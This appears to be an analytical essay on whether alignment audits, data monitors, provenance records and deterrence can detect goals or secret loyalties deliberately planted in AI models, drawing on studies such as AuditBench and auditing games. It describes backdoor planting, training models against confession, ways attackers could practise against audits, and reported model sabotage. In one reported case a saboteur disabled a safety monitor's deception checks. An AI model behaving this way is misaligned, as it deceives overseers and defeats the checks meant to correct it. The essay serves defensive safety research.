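Anthropic's risk ratings depend on the model probably not being hostile, as well as on safeguards, so the claim that those safeguards work on any hostile model wouldn't justify leaving out a separate assessment of planted goals. In the pilot report, Anthropic says it relies on the limits of Opus 4's abilities, the model's lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security that Anthropic calls "incomplete but nontrivial". It adds that substantially weakening any one of these could substantially increase the risk. If someone planted a dangerous goal, Anthropic could no longer rely on the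 model lacking such goals, and the model's similarity to earlier models would be much less informative.

The method Anthropic used in August would make it fairly easy to separate the two kinds of reassurance. The company breaks each covered risk into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. Setting the probability to 1 would give an estimate of the remaining harm if someone had planted a goal. An assessor would still need to check the other two factors against the harm an attacker could arrange, but neither depends on the model probably being fine.

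Anthropic claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has a hidden goal that affects its behaviour widely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says that the company relies more on such a goal being unlikely than on its own ability to limit the harm. If someone has planted such a goal, its being unlikely no longer offers any protection, and only the "somewhat likely" claim remains.

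## How well do audits find objectives planted for the test?

Nearly everything researchers know about how well alignment audits work comes from model organisms with planted goals. In published tests, auditors found these goals in anywhere from almost every attempt to none, depending on what they could see and how the researchers made the model. Auditors have practised on little else, which seems to favour the claim that audits protect against engineered misalignment, but that practice has not made them reliably successful. Companies rely on these audits, and Anthropic, for example, lists them among its current safeguards against sabotage by its models.

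### Auditors who could read the training data

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published the results of a blind auditing game, summarised in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One group of researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fairly small model, to pursue a hidden goal. Four other teams knew only that something was wrong with the model and tried to work out what.

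The goal was to get high scores from reward models. Developers commonly train a reward model to imitate human ratings, and then train a chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that includes chocolate, even one for an omelette. They taught Claude about all 52 but trained it to exploit only 47, and it also exploited errors outside the 47. Nothing links these habits except the belief that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that Claude was pursuing high scores from reward models in general. They also trained it never to admit this goal.

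After the teams had investigated for a while, the researchers told them about one of the habits. Each team had to explain what caused it and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams that could look through a sample of the model's training data gave the right explanation and identified the 52 errors. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

The data helped so much because it contained the answer. A very small part of the sample was documents about the errors that reward models make. Once a team found these documents, it could read the full list of errors there or ask the model for all the information it had on the subject.

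Anthropic warns that a real model's data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams. If one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. The three successful teams also found the same goal in the same model, which is much weaker evidence than three teams finding three different goals.

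Still, access to the training data probably makes some difference. Anthropic expects a backdoor planted through poisoned data to leave detectable signs in the training data or the training tasks. A company that audits its own model can look for those signs, but a government department that buys a finished model usually can't, so it is in much the same position as the team that failed. Access to the data may also not help if the person who planted the goal decides which data the auditors receive.

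### More than one way to plant the same behaviour

With only one model, it is hard to know whether the auditors were good or the goal was easy to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours so that researchers could compare auditing tools on all of them. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are conspicuous, while others appear only in certain situations. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

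The researchers planted each behaviour either by training a model on documents that describe a model with the behaviour or by training it on conversations in which a model displays it. The resulting models often confessed when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

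The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for more than 11,000 runs. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
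|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, and a second AI writes many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with the same help from a second AI | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without a second AI | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through test scenarios | 30.9% |
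| Changes to the model's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three techniques made almost no difference when the agent had to think of the prompts itself. They helped a lot when a second AI wrote a large variety of prompts, so the gain probably came mainly from trying more things.

How the researchers had trained the model affected the agent's success rate even more than the choice of tool did. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent do worse than it did with ordinary chat, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

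The best tool's results varied widely between kinds of model, so a result on one kind can be misleading. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, models trained on documents about their own behaviour. This fits with their training, since these models may write another such document when they continue raw text. On models that had learned from conversations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession.

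Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has planted a goal in its model, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit catches 86.6% of planted goals and never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance is about 0.14%. If it catches 22.2%, the remaining chance is about 0.78%, so the company has learned very little. The company can't know which catch rate is closer to the truth unless it knows how an attacker would have made the model.

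The agent's success was made easier by knowing that a behaviour had been planted and by having as many as ten guesses. All 56 models had something to find, so the results also don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. On the other hand, the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, working with a limited budget, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that better tools would probably improve its performance.

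### What people add to an automated audit

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. They ran it on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. Two were benign, and the researchers had trained the other three to sabotage that work. They called these saboteurs overt because they had not trained them to make the sabotage hard to detect or to evade the audit. Two of the saboteurs had learned mainly from examples of subtle sabotage and the third from examples of blatant sabotage.

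Petri first produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and got all five right. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Without Bowman, the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Petri produces a summary report and average scores for various kinds of bad behaviour for each model, and these exposed the model that had learned blatant sabotage. They didn't distinguish the other two saboteurs from the benign models. Bowman caught those two by reading some of the conversations with the highest scores.

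Some of the evidence was hard to mistake once someone read it. When a user asked the blatant saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, it stopped the crashes by making the monitor's checks for deception and self-preservation return nothing. Another saboteur refused an improper demand to release an AI model, which looked good from the outside. But in its reasoning, it wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and considered whether the demand was a test it could pass to gain trust.

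Petri's notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage too, but the evidence got lost when Petri combined thousands of conversations into one report. Suppose 10 conversations out of 2,000 deserve a score of 9, where a benign model would have scored 2. They raise the average by only 0.035, which is easy to miss if the model also misbehaves in many minor ways.

The benign models in the test misbehaved in minor ways, more than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells. One gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own if it had compared the saboteurs with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. So the result of one in three may understate what automation can do. But that comparison would have worked only because the saboteurs behaved badly in general. The researchers leave it to future work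 to make saboteurs that otherwise behave as well as a normal Claude model.

The agent in AuditBench also had trouble using evidence. One planted behaviour is to become drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. The agent also tended to follow up whatever appeared in Petri's results instead of exploring for itself. With those results, the number of runs in which it identified the planted behaviour rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 for a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 for a model that withholds information when users might harm animals.

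In an earlier exercise, Anthropic ran an automated audit, with no human involvement, on versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 that were each instructed to behave oddly in one of ten ways. According to Anthropic, the audit identified seven of the ten behaviors. One it missed was quietly putting too little effort into research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. A person reading individual conversations may miss this too, because no single conversation has to show it clearly.

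### Does it help to look inside the model?

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models with backdoors that persisted through safety training. This was bad news for any developer who hoped to remove a planted behaviour without first finding it. Researchers also found a way to detect such a model as it defected, with a probe, as Sheshadri and colleagues note in their review of white-box methods. A linear probe is a very simple detector. If x is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at some point, the probe calculates

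score = w · x + b

where w and b are numbers chosen so that the score is high when the model is defecting and low when it isn't.

A probe like this can only detect defection while it is happening, so auditors still need an input that triggers the backdoor. A company can avoid needing that input by running the probe on everything the model does after release, but the probe is then a monitoring tool, and the harmful act may already be under way when it detects the defection.

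Later research has tried to find hidden goals without the trigger. The fastest team in the 2025 auditing game used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into "features" that people can often interpret. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found one related to errors in reward models. That feature led the team to the crucial training documents in 90 minutes.

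The researcher seemed to have extracted information that the model contained but didn't reveal. But when the researchers later searched the training data for documents similar in meaning to the same sentence, they found the crucial documents just as effectively. The interpretability tool did better than this kind of search when the auditor didn't know what to search for. For example, if the model puts chocolate in an omelette, a search for similar text only finds more recipes. The features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward models, and by switching them on and off, the researchers could show that these features caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic nevertheless says that this work doesn't settle whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

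The AuditBench results are less favourable. On the easiest group of models, access to one of five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training against confession, the tools made almost no difference. On both groups with the stronger training, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with ordinary chat.

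Some tools helped the agent with particular models. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the easiest group, the agent detected this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with two of the black-box tools. The sparse autoencoder helped because its features about regulation gave the agent ideas for what to ask. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that was too positive towards Anthropic's researchers. The tool that did help made the model write the user's messages. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treats people from different AI companies.

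This is evidence against current white-box tools more than against white-box access. The tools' raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, and the researchers had to filter it several times before it was usable. An auditor with access to the weights can also use every black-box tool, so the access does no harm if the auditor chooses tools well. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

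The most useful white-box method may be to compare a model's internal activity before and after extra training. Minder and colleagues did this and could infer what the training had been about significantly more accurately than by questioning the model. This method requires a copy of the model from before the tampering. A developer may well have one if someone planted the goal late in training, but won't if the goal was in the data from the beginning. A customer who has only the finished model is unlikely to have one.

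White-box access also lets auditors make it harder for a model to recognise a test. In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition and reran some of its tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. This is mildly reassuring, though Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

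### Can a model keep a secret?

Some audits succeed because the model's output reveals its objective. In the 2025 game, the auditors wrote the opening of a private note for the model to continue, and the continuation sometimes included a reminder to avoid mentioning reward models. When researchers gave one of the overt saboteurs the words "The next time I'm deployed," it completed the sentence with a plan to sabotage Anthropic using vulnerabilities and backdoors, though Bowman didn't find this during the test.

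If models are generally bad at keeping secrets, that could help protect against planted goals too. Anthropic tested how well its recent models keep secrets by giving them a password and telling them never to reveal it. An AI investigator, set up like the one in the alignment audit, then tried to get the password out of them in long conversations. Anthropic reports that none of the models could keep it reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.5 did worse, at about the same level as each other, mostly because they were more likely to reveal the password when the investigator wrote the start of their answer.

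Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview secret side tasks, as it had done with Opus 4. Mythos Preview went unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, whereas earlier models almost never did when they reasoned at length. When researchers told Mythos Preview to act only if it was confident of staying hidden, it attempted just one of the tasks and went unnoticed in about 35% of those attempts. The same instruction made it less successful in a second set of tasks, so the 35% may be a coincidence.

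Anthropic is moderately confident that Mythos Preview couldn't keep a consistent hidden goal secret during an audit, but says these tests may be unrealistically hard for the model because the secret is in the instructions it is reading. A planted goal would be in the weights, and the attacker could train the model not to talk about it. In AuditBench, Llama 3.3, a much weaker model than Mythos Preview, gave away its behaviour far less often after training against confession, even in response to prompts it hadn't seen in training. The password test measures how well a model can follow an instruction to keep quiet, and a model trained to keep quiet may do much better.

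The models in these studies may also have confessed because of the way the researchers planted the goals. Treutlein and colleagues raise this possibility about their own saboteurs, which learned from the outputs of a model explicitly instructed to commit sabotage. They think a more realistic saboteur might not confess. They don't believe the audit depended on the confessions, because Bowman also found acts of sabotage by all three saboteurs.

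### Would an attacker's model be as easy to catch?

These results are evidence of protection only if detection rates on the researchers' models also apply to an attacker's. An attacker's model may be easier to catch. Researchers can train a test model however they like, but an attacker inside a company may have only one chance, has to get the training past colleagues, and can't let the model become noticeably worse at its job. Many attackers' models would probably be clumsier than those in AuditBench.

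The AuditBench models got their behaviours from a small amount of extra training on one subject, and work by Minder and colleagues suggests that such training leaves a narrow, readable trace inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues mention this as a limitation, because a goal that emerged by accident might be spread more widely and be harder to see. The limitation matters less for engineered misalignment, since an attacker who adds a goal late in training may leave the same kind of trace.

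Audits have had mixed results with problems that nobody planted. For a study of emergent misalignment, Anthropic's researchers made four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 subtly misaligned using realistic variants of the company's normal training. Anthropic reports that the automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than the comparison models, and that a brief human review found highly concerning deception in each. But later models hacked real websites during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk in August because of the uncertainty after these incidents.

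Practice on planted goals doesn't guarantee that auditors will find accidental ones. It may not prepare them well for an attacker's goals either, because most of the researchers didn't try very hard to hide what they planted. Among Anthropic's earlier major exercises, only the 2025 game used a model extensively optimised to make its flaw hard to find, and the one team without access to the training data failed to diagnose it. AuditBench has many more models, but it uses only four combinations of training methods, and its main results come from a single base model. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which combination best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models.

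The models in these exercises are also older and mostly weaker than the ones companies are most worried about. Anthropic says Mythos Preview is much more capable than the Sonnet 4 models in its misalignment study, and that this significantly limits its confidence that the findings will generalise. Auditing agents should improve too, but they may not improve as quickly as models' ability to hide things.

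Rare behaviour is hard for an audit to find, even if the model doesn't try to hide it. Suppose a behaviour appears in one out of every 10,000 conversations of the kind that auditors try. An audit of 2,100 conversations has about a 19% chance of containing at least one example, and someone still has to notice it. Over a million similar conversations with users, the behaviour would appear about 100 times. If the behaviour needs a situation that the auditors never create, more conversations won't help.

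Anthropic argues that narrow misalignment of this kind tends to be less dangerous, because the situations that trigger it may not be those where the model could do the most damage. This makes sense when the triggers arise by chance, but an attacker would choose them and could pick the situations where the model can do the most damage.

In Anthropic's most recent exercise at the time of the Mythos Preview assessment, its audit missed the planted behaviour. Researchers had trained a model to put flaws into code only under conditions that build up over several sessions of use. They chose this behaviour because it would be hard for an audit to detect, but they didn't train the model to lie about it. Anthropic says the result is consistent with its view that audits may not detect behaviour that occurs rarely or never during the tests. It also says its own staff don't currently use its models in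 a way that would set off this behaviour, though a new tool could change that.

Anthropic's other safeguards did catch this model. Its monitoring detected the flawed code when the model produced it, and its training-data checks detected the data the researchers had used. The monitoring also flagged all three overt saboteurs, including the two that the automated audit had failed to distinguish from benign models.

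## What changes when an intelligent attacker chooses the goal?

A person who wants to plant a goal can first study the company's defences and look for gaps in its audits. Ordinary training sometimes produces a dangerous goal, but without any such search. Defenders also have some advantages against an attacker, who has to get into the development process, usually has something to lose, and needs the model to end up with one particular goal.

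| Feature of a planted goal | What it affects | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can practise against the audit | Mainly transfer, and also range | Attacker |
| The attacker has to change something during development | Integrity | Defender, if the records are reliable |
| Someone can punish the attacker | How often people try; it depends on integrity and response | Defender |
| The attacker needs one specific goal | How often attempts succeed; range when they fail | Defender, or sometimes nobody |

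### Practising against the audit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit catches 90% of the planted models that researchers have tried it on. An attacker with a copy of the audit makes 20 versions of a model and tests each one in private. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The attacker chooses a version of the model whose planted goal the audit misses. The company then runs the audit, finds nothing, and still thinks it had a 90% chance of catching a planted goal. The researchers measured that rate correctly on their own models, but it doesn't transfer to a model chosen because it passes the audit.

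In practice it would be harder than this. Versions made in similar ways will tend to fail in similar ways, so 20 attempts may be worth only a few independent ones. A version can also pass once by luck. The AuditBench agent often found a model's behaviour in some runs and missed it in others, so an attacker would have to repeat the tests. But an attacker learns from each failure, so later versions should be better than the first. Some of the tools are freely available, such as Petri, which is open source. The attacker can also do much of the work on computers outside the company, where the company doesn't log activity.

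A company can also accidentally select a model for passing its audit, by retraining the model to remove whatever the audit finds and repeating this until the audit finds nothing. It can limit this problem by holding back some tests and never training against them. Unseen tests also help against an attacker, who can't practise on them.

But secrecy has drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing work on data filters between teams, so that no single insider understands the whole system. They admit that this slows people down, could make the filters worse, and concentrates power among the few researchers who do understand the whole system, one of whom could be the attacker.

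A company can also design part of the audit after training has finished, so that nobody could have practised on that part while planting the goal.

Unlike an accidental goal, a planted one comes from a procedure that defenders might be able to reproduce to learn how to detect it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that a defender with at least as much skill and computing power as the attacker could run the same procedure, study the signs it leaves in the model, and look for them elsewhere. It calls this a "pretty weak claim", because a way of planting a goal may not come with a way of detecting it. The defender would also have to guess which procedure the attacker used.

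Control should lose less from an attacker's practice than audits do, because a good red team has already done much of the attacker's practising.

### What an attacker leaves behind

An attacker has to plant a goal somewhere, such as in the training data, the training code, the human ratings or the weights. A company can guard these with access controls, code review and a rule that two people must approve each change. An attacker who gets past these defenses may still leave evidence in the logs, the code history, the data or the differences between saved versions of the model. A goal that emerges by accident involves no tampering, so tighter security wouldn't have prevented it and the access logs will look normal.

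Banerjee and Aarne say that crude tampering with a model's weights, such as setting many of them to zero or adding random noise, leaves clear signs. Developers regularly save the model during training and record how many errors it makes, so a sudden drop in quality stands out.

A planted loyalty doesn't have to make the model worse, though. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger used KL divergence to measure how much their loyal models differed from the originals on ordinary conversations. KL divergence is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it was below 0.006 for each of the four main models. Anyone who compared the weights could tell that they had changed, but legitimate training changes the weights too.

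The attacker may also leave evidence while planting the loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that planting a capable loyalty would probably be too hard for one researcher without a lot of help from AI. The attacker would therefore have to tell an automated researcher what to do, probably in plain language, and the company could search its chat logs for such instructions. Searching the logs is a good idea for companies that let AIs do much of their research, but it only works if the attacker uses a system that the company monitors.

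An attacker who wants lasting influence has to affect later models. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyal model can favour its principal in countless ways, but can only pass its loyalty on by interfering with its successor's development. Defenders can therefore concentrate on the places where that interference has to happen, such as the successor's training data. They would have the same advantage against an accidentally misaligned model that wanted to spread its goal, because it would have to interfere in the same places.

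Planted goals are less likely than accidental misalignment to appear at several companies at once. Accidental misalignment might affect all the companies' models together, because the companies train in similar ways and face the same technical problem. But if an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising each of three companies, and the chances are independent, the chance of compromising all three is 0.0008%. A government could therefore have the companies' models check one another's work. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* warns that this cross-check stops working if one company pulls far ahead of the others, and considers such a lead more likely than not.

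### How well can a monitor spot poisoned data?

Lamerton and Roger also tested whether an AI monitor could find the data they had used to plant the loyalty. They mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones, so that 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data was poisoned. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. They counted how many of the conversations with the top rating were poisoned.

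| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 36% to 92% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 6% to 79% |

The result comes from only 15 conversations, and one different rating in the last row could have changed 33% to 50% or to zero. The confidence intervals calculated from the counts overlap so much that the decline from 71% to 33% could be chance.

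Some decline is to be expected, however, because the monitor gave two false alarms in each sample while real finds fell as poisoned conversations became rarer. Samples of 100 would contain, on average, about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations, so the top rating probably picked out between a third and a half of them each time. The monitor may therefore have been about equally good in all three tests.

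Lamerton and Roger say that a single flagged sample is enough to trigger an investigation, even at the lowest share of poisoned conversations. This seems right if someone reads the flagged samples carefully, since a conversation that urges violence on behalf of a politician is hard to explain away.

False alarms become a much bigger problem when poison is very rare. Banerjee and Aarne's example of 250 poisoned documents in a training set of 100 trillion tokens is about one document in 350 million, if the documents are of similar length. A monitor that caught 40% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would flag about 17 million harmless documents for each poisoned one it caught, too many for anyone to read. Data monitoring is therefore much more promising for the smaller, mostly private datasets used later in training than for text from the open internet.

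Lamerton and Roger's data was also fairly easy to recognise because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts. Banerjee and Aarne cite other research in which poisoned data got past similar checks.

### Does a loyalty need more poison than a backdoor?

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* predicts that planting a loyalty takes much more data than planting a simple backdoor, because a general goal should be harder to teach than a fixed response to a trigger. If so, a monitor has more chances to notice it.

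Lamerton and Roger's experiments give some support to this view. They trained one model to say that it loved the politician whenever it saw a particular sentence, and after 896 training samples it did so every time. They trained the secret loyalty with the full set of about 60,000 samples, and the resulting models showed it in only about 70% of the test conversations where they should have. The researchers think the difference comes from how complicated the behaviour is. But they compared a single fixed sentence with one fairly narrow loyalty, and they weren't trying to find the smallest amount of data that would work, so a better attacker might need much less.

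People disagree about whether planting a secret loyalty takes much data. In the comments on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a reader objects that models can already take on a new persona in response to a signal, and suspects that adding a secret loyalty to the persona would not take much more training. The author replies that imitating a known character is very different from reasoning strategically on someone's behalf. As far as I can tell, nobody has trained a broad enough loyalty to settle this.

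### Records of where the data came from

A company can also check where its data came from, without anyone having to recognise the poison. If a batch of conversations has no recorded source, or if the record shows someone changed it late at night without approval, the company can investigate even if every conversation looks harmless. In their research agenda, Kwon and colleagues therefore advise AI developers to treat the integrity of the training process as a security problem and to apply strict access rules to executives too.

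Banerjee and Aarne describe good records as ones where the company would note the address and collection time of text from the internet, and which model wrote any AI-written text. The company would log every filter and edit, require more than one person to approve changes, and store the data on systems where no one can overwrite old entries. It would fingerprint the data regularly to check that nothing had changed. Data from outside suppliers would need extra care, because the company can't see how the supplier made it.

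The company could test whether its filters still work by slipping in samples it knows are malicious. If the filters miss them, someone may have tampered with the filters. This checks the integrity condition, which the company otherwise tends to assume holds.

Complete records of the training itself would be expensive to store. If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, saving them once takes 2 terabytes, and saving them after each of 100,000 training steps takes 200 petabytes. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally store other information for each step too, and they say nobody has a scalable way to do it. Repeating the training to check the result is also difficult, because the same data and code don't normally produce exactly the same model twice.

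These records help defenders a great deal against an outsider or a junior employee, but much less against an insider who can erase or rewrite them.

Training data records also help after an attack. If a company finds a planted goal and knows which data caused it, it can remove that data and train again. The new model should be free of that goal unless the attacker can plant it another way. Retraining is less reassuring when the goal arose by accident, because the same kind of training may produce another unintended goal.

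### When does punishment deter an attacker?

Training can't be afraid of prison, but people can. Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds, B how much the attacker values success, c the chance that someone catches and identifies the attacker, and F how bad the punishment would be for them. An attacker who weighs these up will hold back if

c × F > s × B

Suppose s is 20%. If c is 50%, the punishment has to be at least 0.4 times as bad as success is good to deter an attack. If c is only 5%, it has to be at least four times as bad. Better detection can therefore protect a company by deterring attacks, and a company with poor records can't make up for them just by threatening harsher punishment.

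Deterrence probably works best on ordinary employees, who could lose their careers and their freedom. Even for them, the law is not entirely clear. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested it on an employee who used legitimate access to subvert a model.

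States are harder to punish, because a company can dismiss a spy but the government that sent the spy can recruit another. People who hope to take over a country are also hard to deter, because B is enormous. They also expect to control the courts if they succeed, so punishment can only deter them if they could be caught before then.

Identifying the attacker may be difficult even after an audit finds the loyalty. If a model favours its company's chief executive, the executive may have arranged it, but Grok 4 started consulting its owner's views without anyone admitting to having planned it. A rival could also have planted the loyalty to make the executive look guilty. A loyalty that someone has clearly trained the model to hide is more suspicious than an open preference. Still, some researchers build disloyal models for legitimate experiments, and a culprit could claim that data from such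 an experiment had leaked into the real training set. The company would need records that connect the change to a person.

The control argument assumes from the start that the model is hostile, so it doesn't rely on deterrence. But deterrence makes a hostile model less likely, which matters a lot for a company whose safeguards would only be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

### The attacker needs one particular goal

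Accidental misalignment can give a model any goal, but an attacker succeeds only if the model ends up with the goal the attacker intended. The attacker therefore has to solve a version of the alignment problem, in secret and without the AI company's full resources. If giving models specific goals is hard, that difficulty should prevent many planted loyalties, but it won't prevent accidental misalignment.

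*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical attacker who wants Anthropic's Claude to serve Kim Jong Un. The attacker wants the model to behave normally nearly all the time, but to nudge users towards North Korea's view when they discuss sanctions or nuclear policy. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, or to be malicious in all sorts of conversations, which somebody would probably notice. The author nevertheless sees little evidence that such unintended behaviour will stop attackers, because published experiments have produced loyalties that worked as intended.

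One of those experiments gives mixed evidence on this point. Lamerton and Roger's main models almost never showed loyalty to the wrong politician, but a version trained on simpler data did so in 19 of 100 test conversations, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one. The researchers think the true figure is closer to 13, because the AI judge sometimes flagged harmless answers. The main models also showed the intended loyalty less reliably in conversations that differed from their training. A careful attacker could therefore get a model to follow the intended goal under test conditions, but would have less reason to trust it to do so in a real crisis.

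Later training can also gradually weaken a planted goal, and companies keep updating their models after release. An attacker might therefore want a goal that resists change. That is risky for everyone, because if the model has learned a goal the attacker didn't intend, the attacker may not be able to correct it either.

The company and the attacker can therefore both lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of attempts produce the intended loyalty, 20% produce some other dangerous goal, and the rest do no harm. The attacker succeeds 30% of the time, but the company ends up with a dangerous model 50% of the time. If goals become harder to control, the intended loyalty might appear in only 10% of attempts and some other dangerous goal in 40%. The attacker would then succeed much less often, but the company would still end up with a dangerous model 50% of the time.

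Whether this difficulty protects anyone depends on what failed attempts look like. Models trained on insecure code turned hostile so broadly that the problem was easy to see. If most failures are like that, audits should catch them. A failure that looks like success is more dangerous, because the attacker may give power to a model that has only been pretending to be loyal. A model with a botched goal might do things that a loyal model would presumably avoid because its principal would hate them, such as killing everyone. A red team that only considers what a rational, self-interested person would want from a model is therefore testing too narrow a range.

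The danger of failure might deter some attackers, but it would be unwise to count on that. Someone who wants power badly enough might accept a 90% chance of disaster for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligent AI, especially if the disaster would mostly harm other people.

### Matching research to a company's security

How much an audit can achieve depends on what else the company has secured. In a Forethought research note on data poisoning, Tom Davidson therefore divides detection research into three plans, based on how good a company's security is.

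| | What the company does | What research on detection can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Audits the model, stops anyone from swapping the model in use, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Better data filters, and audits that use the data |
| Plan B | Audits the model and stops swaps, but doesn't track all the data | Better audits of the model alone, and warnings about what they miss |
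| Plan C | Only audits the model | Demonstrations of the danger, to persuade companies to improve their security |

Under Plan C, even a perfect audit gives little protection, because an attacker can swap in a model that the auditors never saw. Davidson calls this purely a security problem. In January 2026 he suspected that frontier AI companies were in this position.

Plan B closes that route, but the attacker can still poison the data without leaving a reliable record. Davidson doesn't expect Plan B to be enough in the end and would use it only while a company works towards Plan A. He still gives it the largest share of new research effort, about 55%, with 40% for Plan A and 5% for Plan C. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, companies may not have time to build anything better than Plan B. If it takes longer, he thinks they will more likely than not have reached Plan A, partly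 because AI will have helped with the engineering.

He proposes experiments run as contests between defenders and a red team. The defenders choose their filters and audits and stop changing them. The red team then tries to plant the most worrying behaviour it can without detection. It gets more advantages, including the chance to practise against the defences, until it succeeds. Next, the defenders improve their methods while the red team's stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. If the defenders keep losing, the researchers look for the least demanding extra security measure that would let them win, such as keeping the filter secret. Under Plan B, the defenders might also get more computing power or the last move, or they might win by preventing the harm without detecting the poison.

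This would test transfer much better than a fixed set of models does. The best result would be a defence that also works against attacks nobody used in the contest.

Davidson wrote that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at the time, and that the worst attacks would become possible only when AI systems matched human experts at AI research. Four months later, black-box audits mostly missed the narrow loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's study, though the monitor found some of the data behind them. A company that had followed Plan A would have had that data to check.

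## Is loyalty to a particular person easier or harder to find?

A secret loyalty always has a beneficiary, so auditors know something about the goal from the start. This should make loyalties easier to find than hidden goals in general. But when Lamerton and Roger audited models they had made loyal to a politician, knowing that there was a beneficiary didn't help until the auditors also knew who it was.

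### Reasons to expect an easier search

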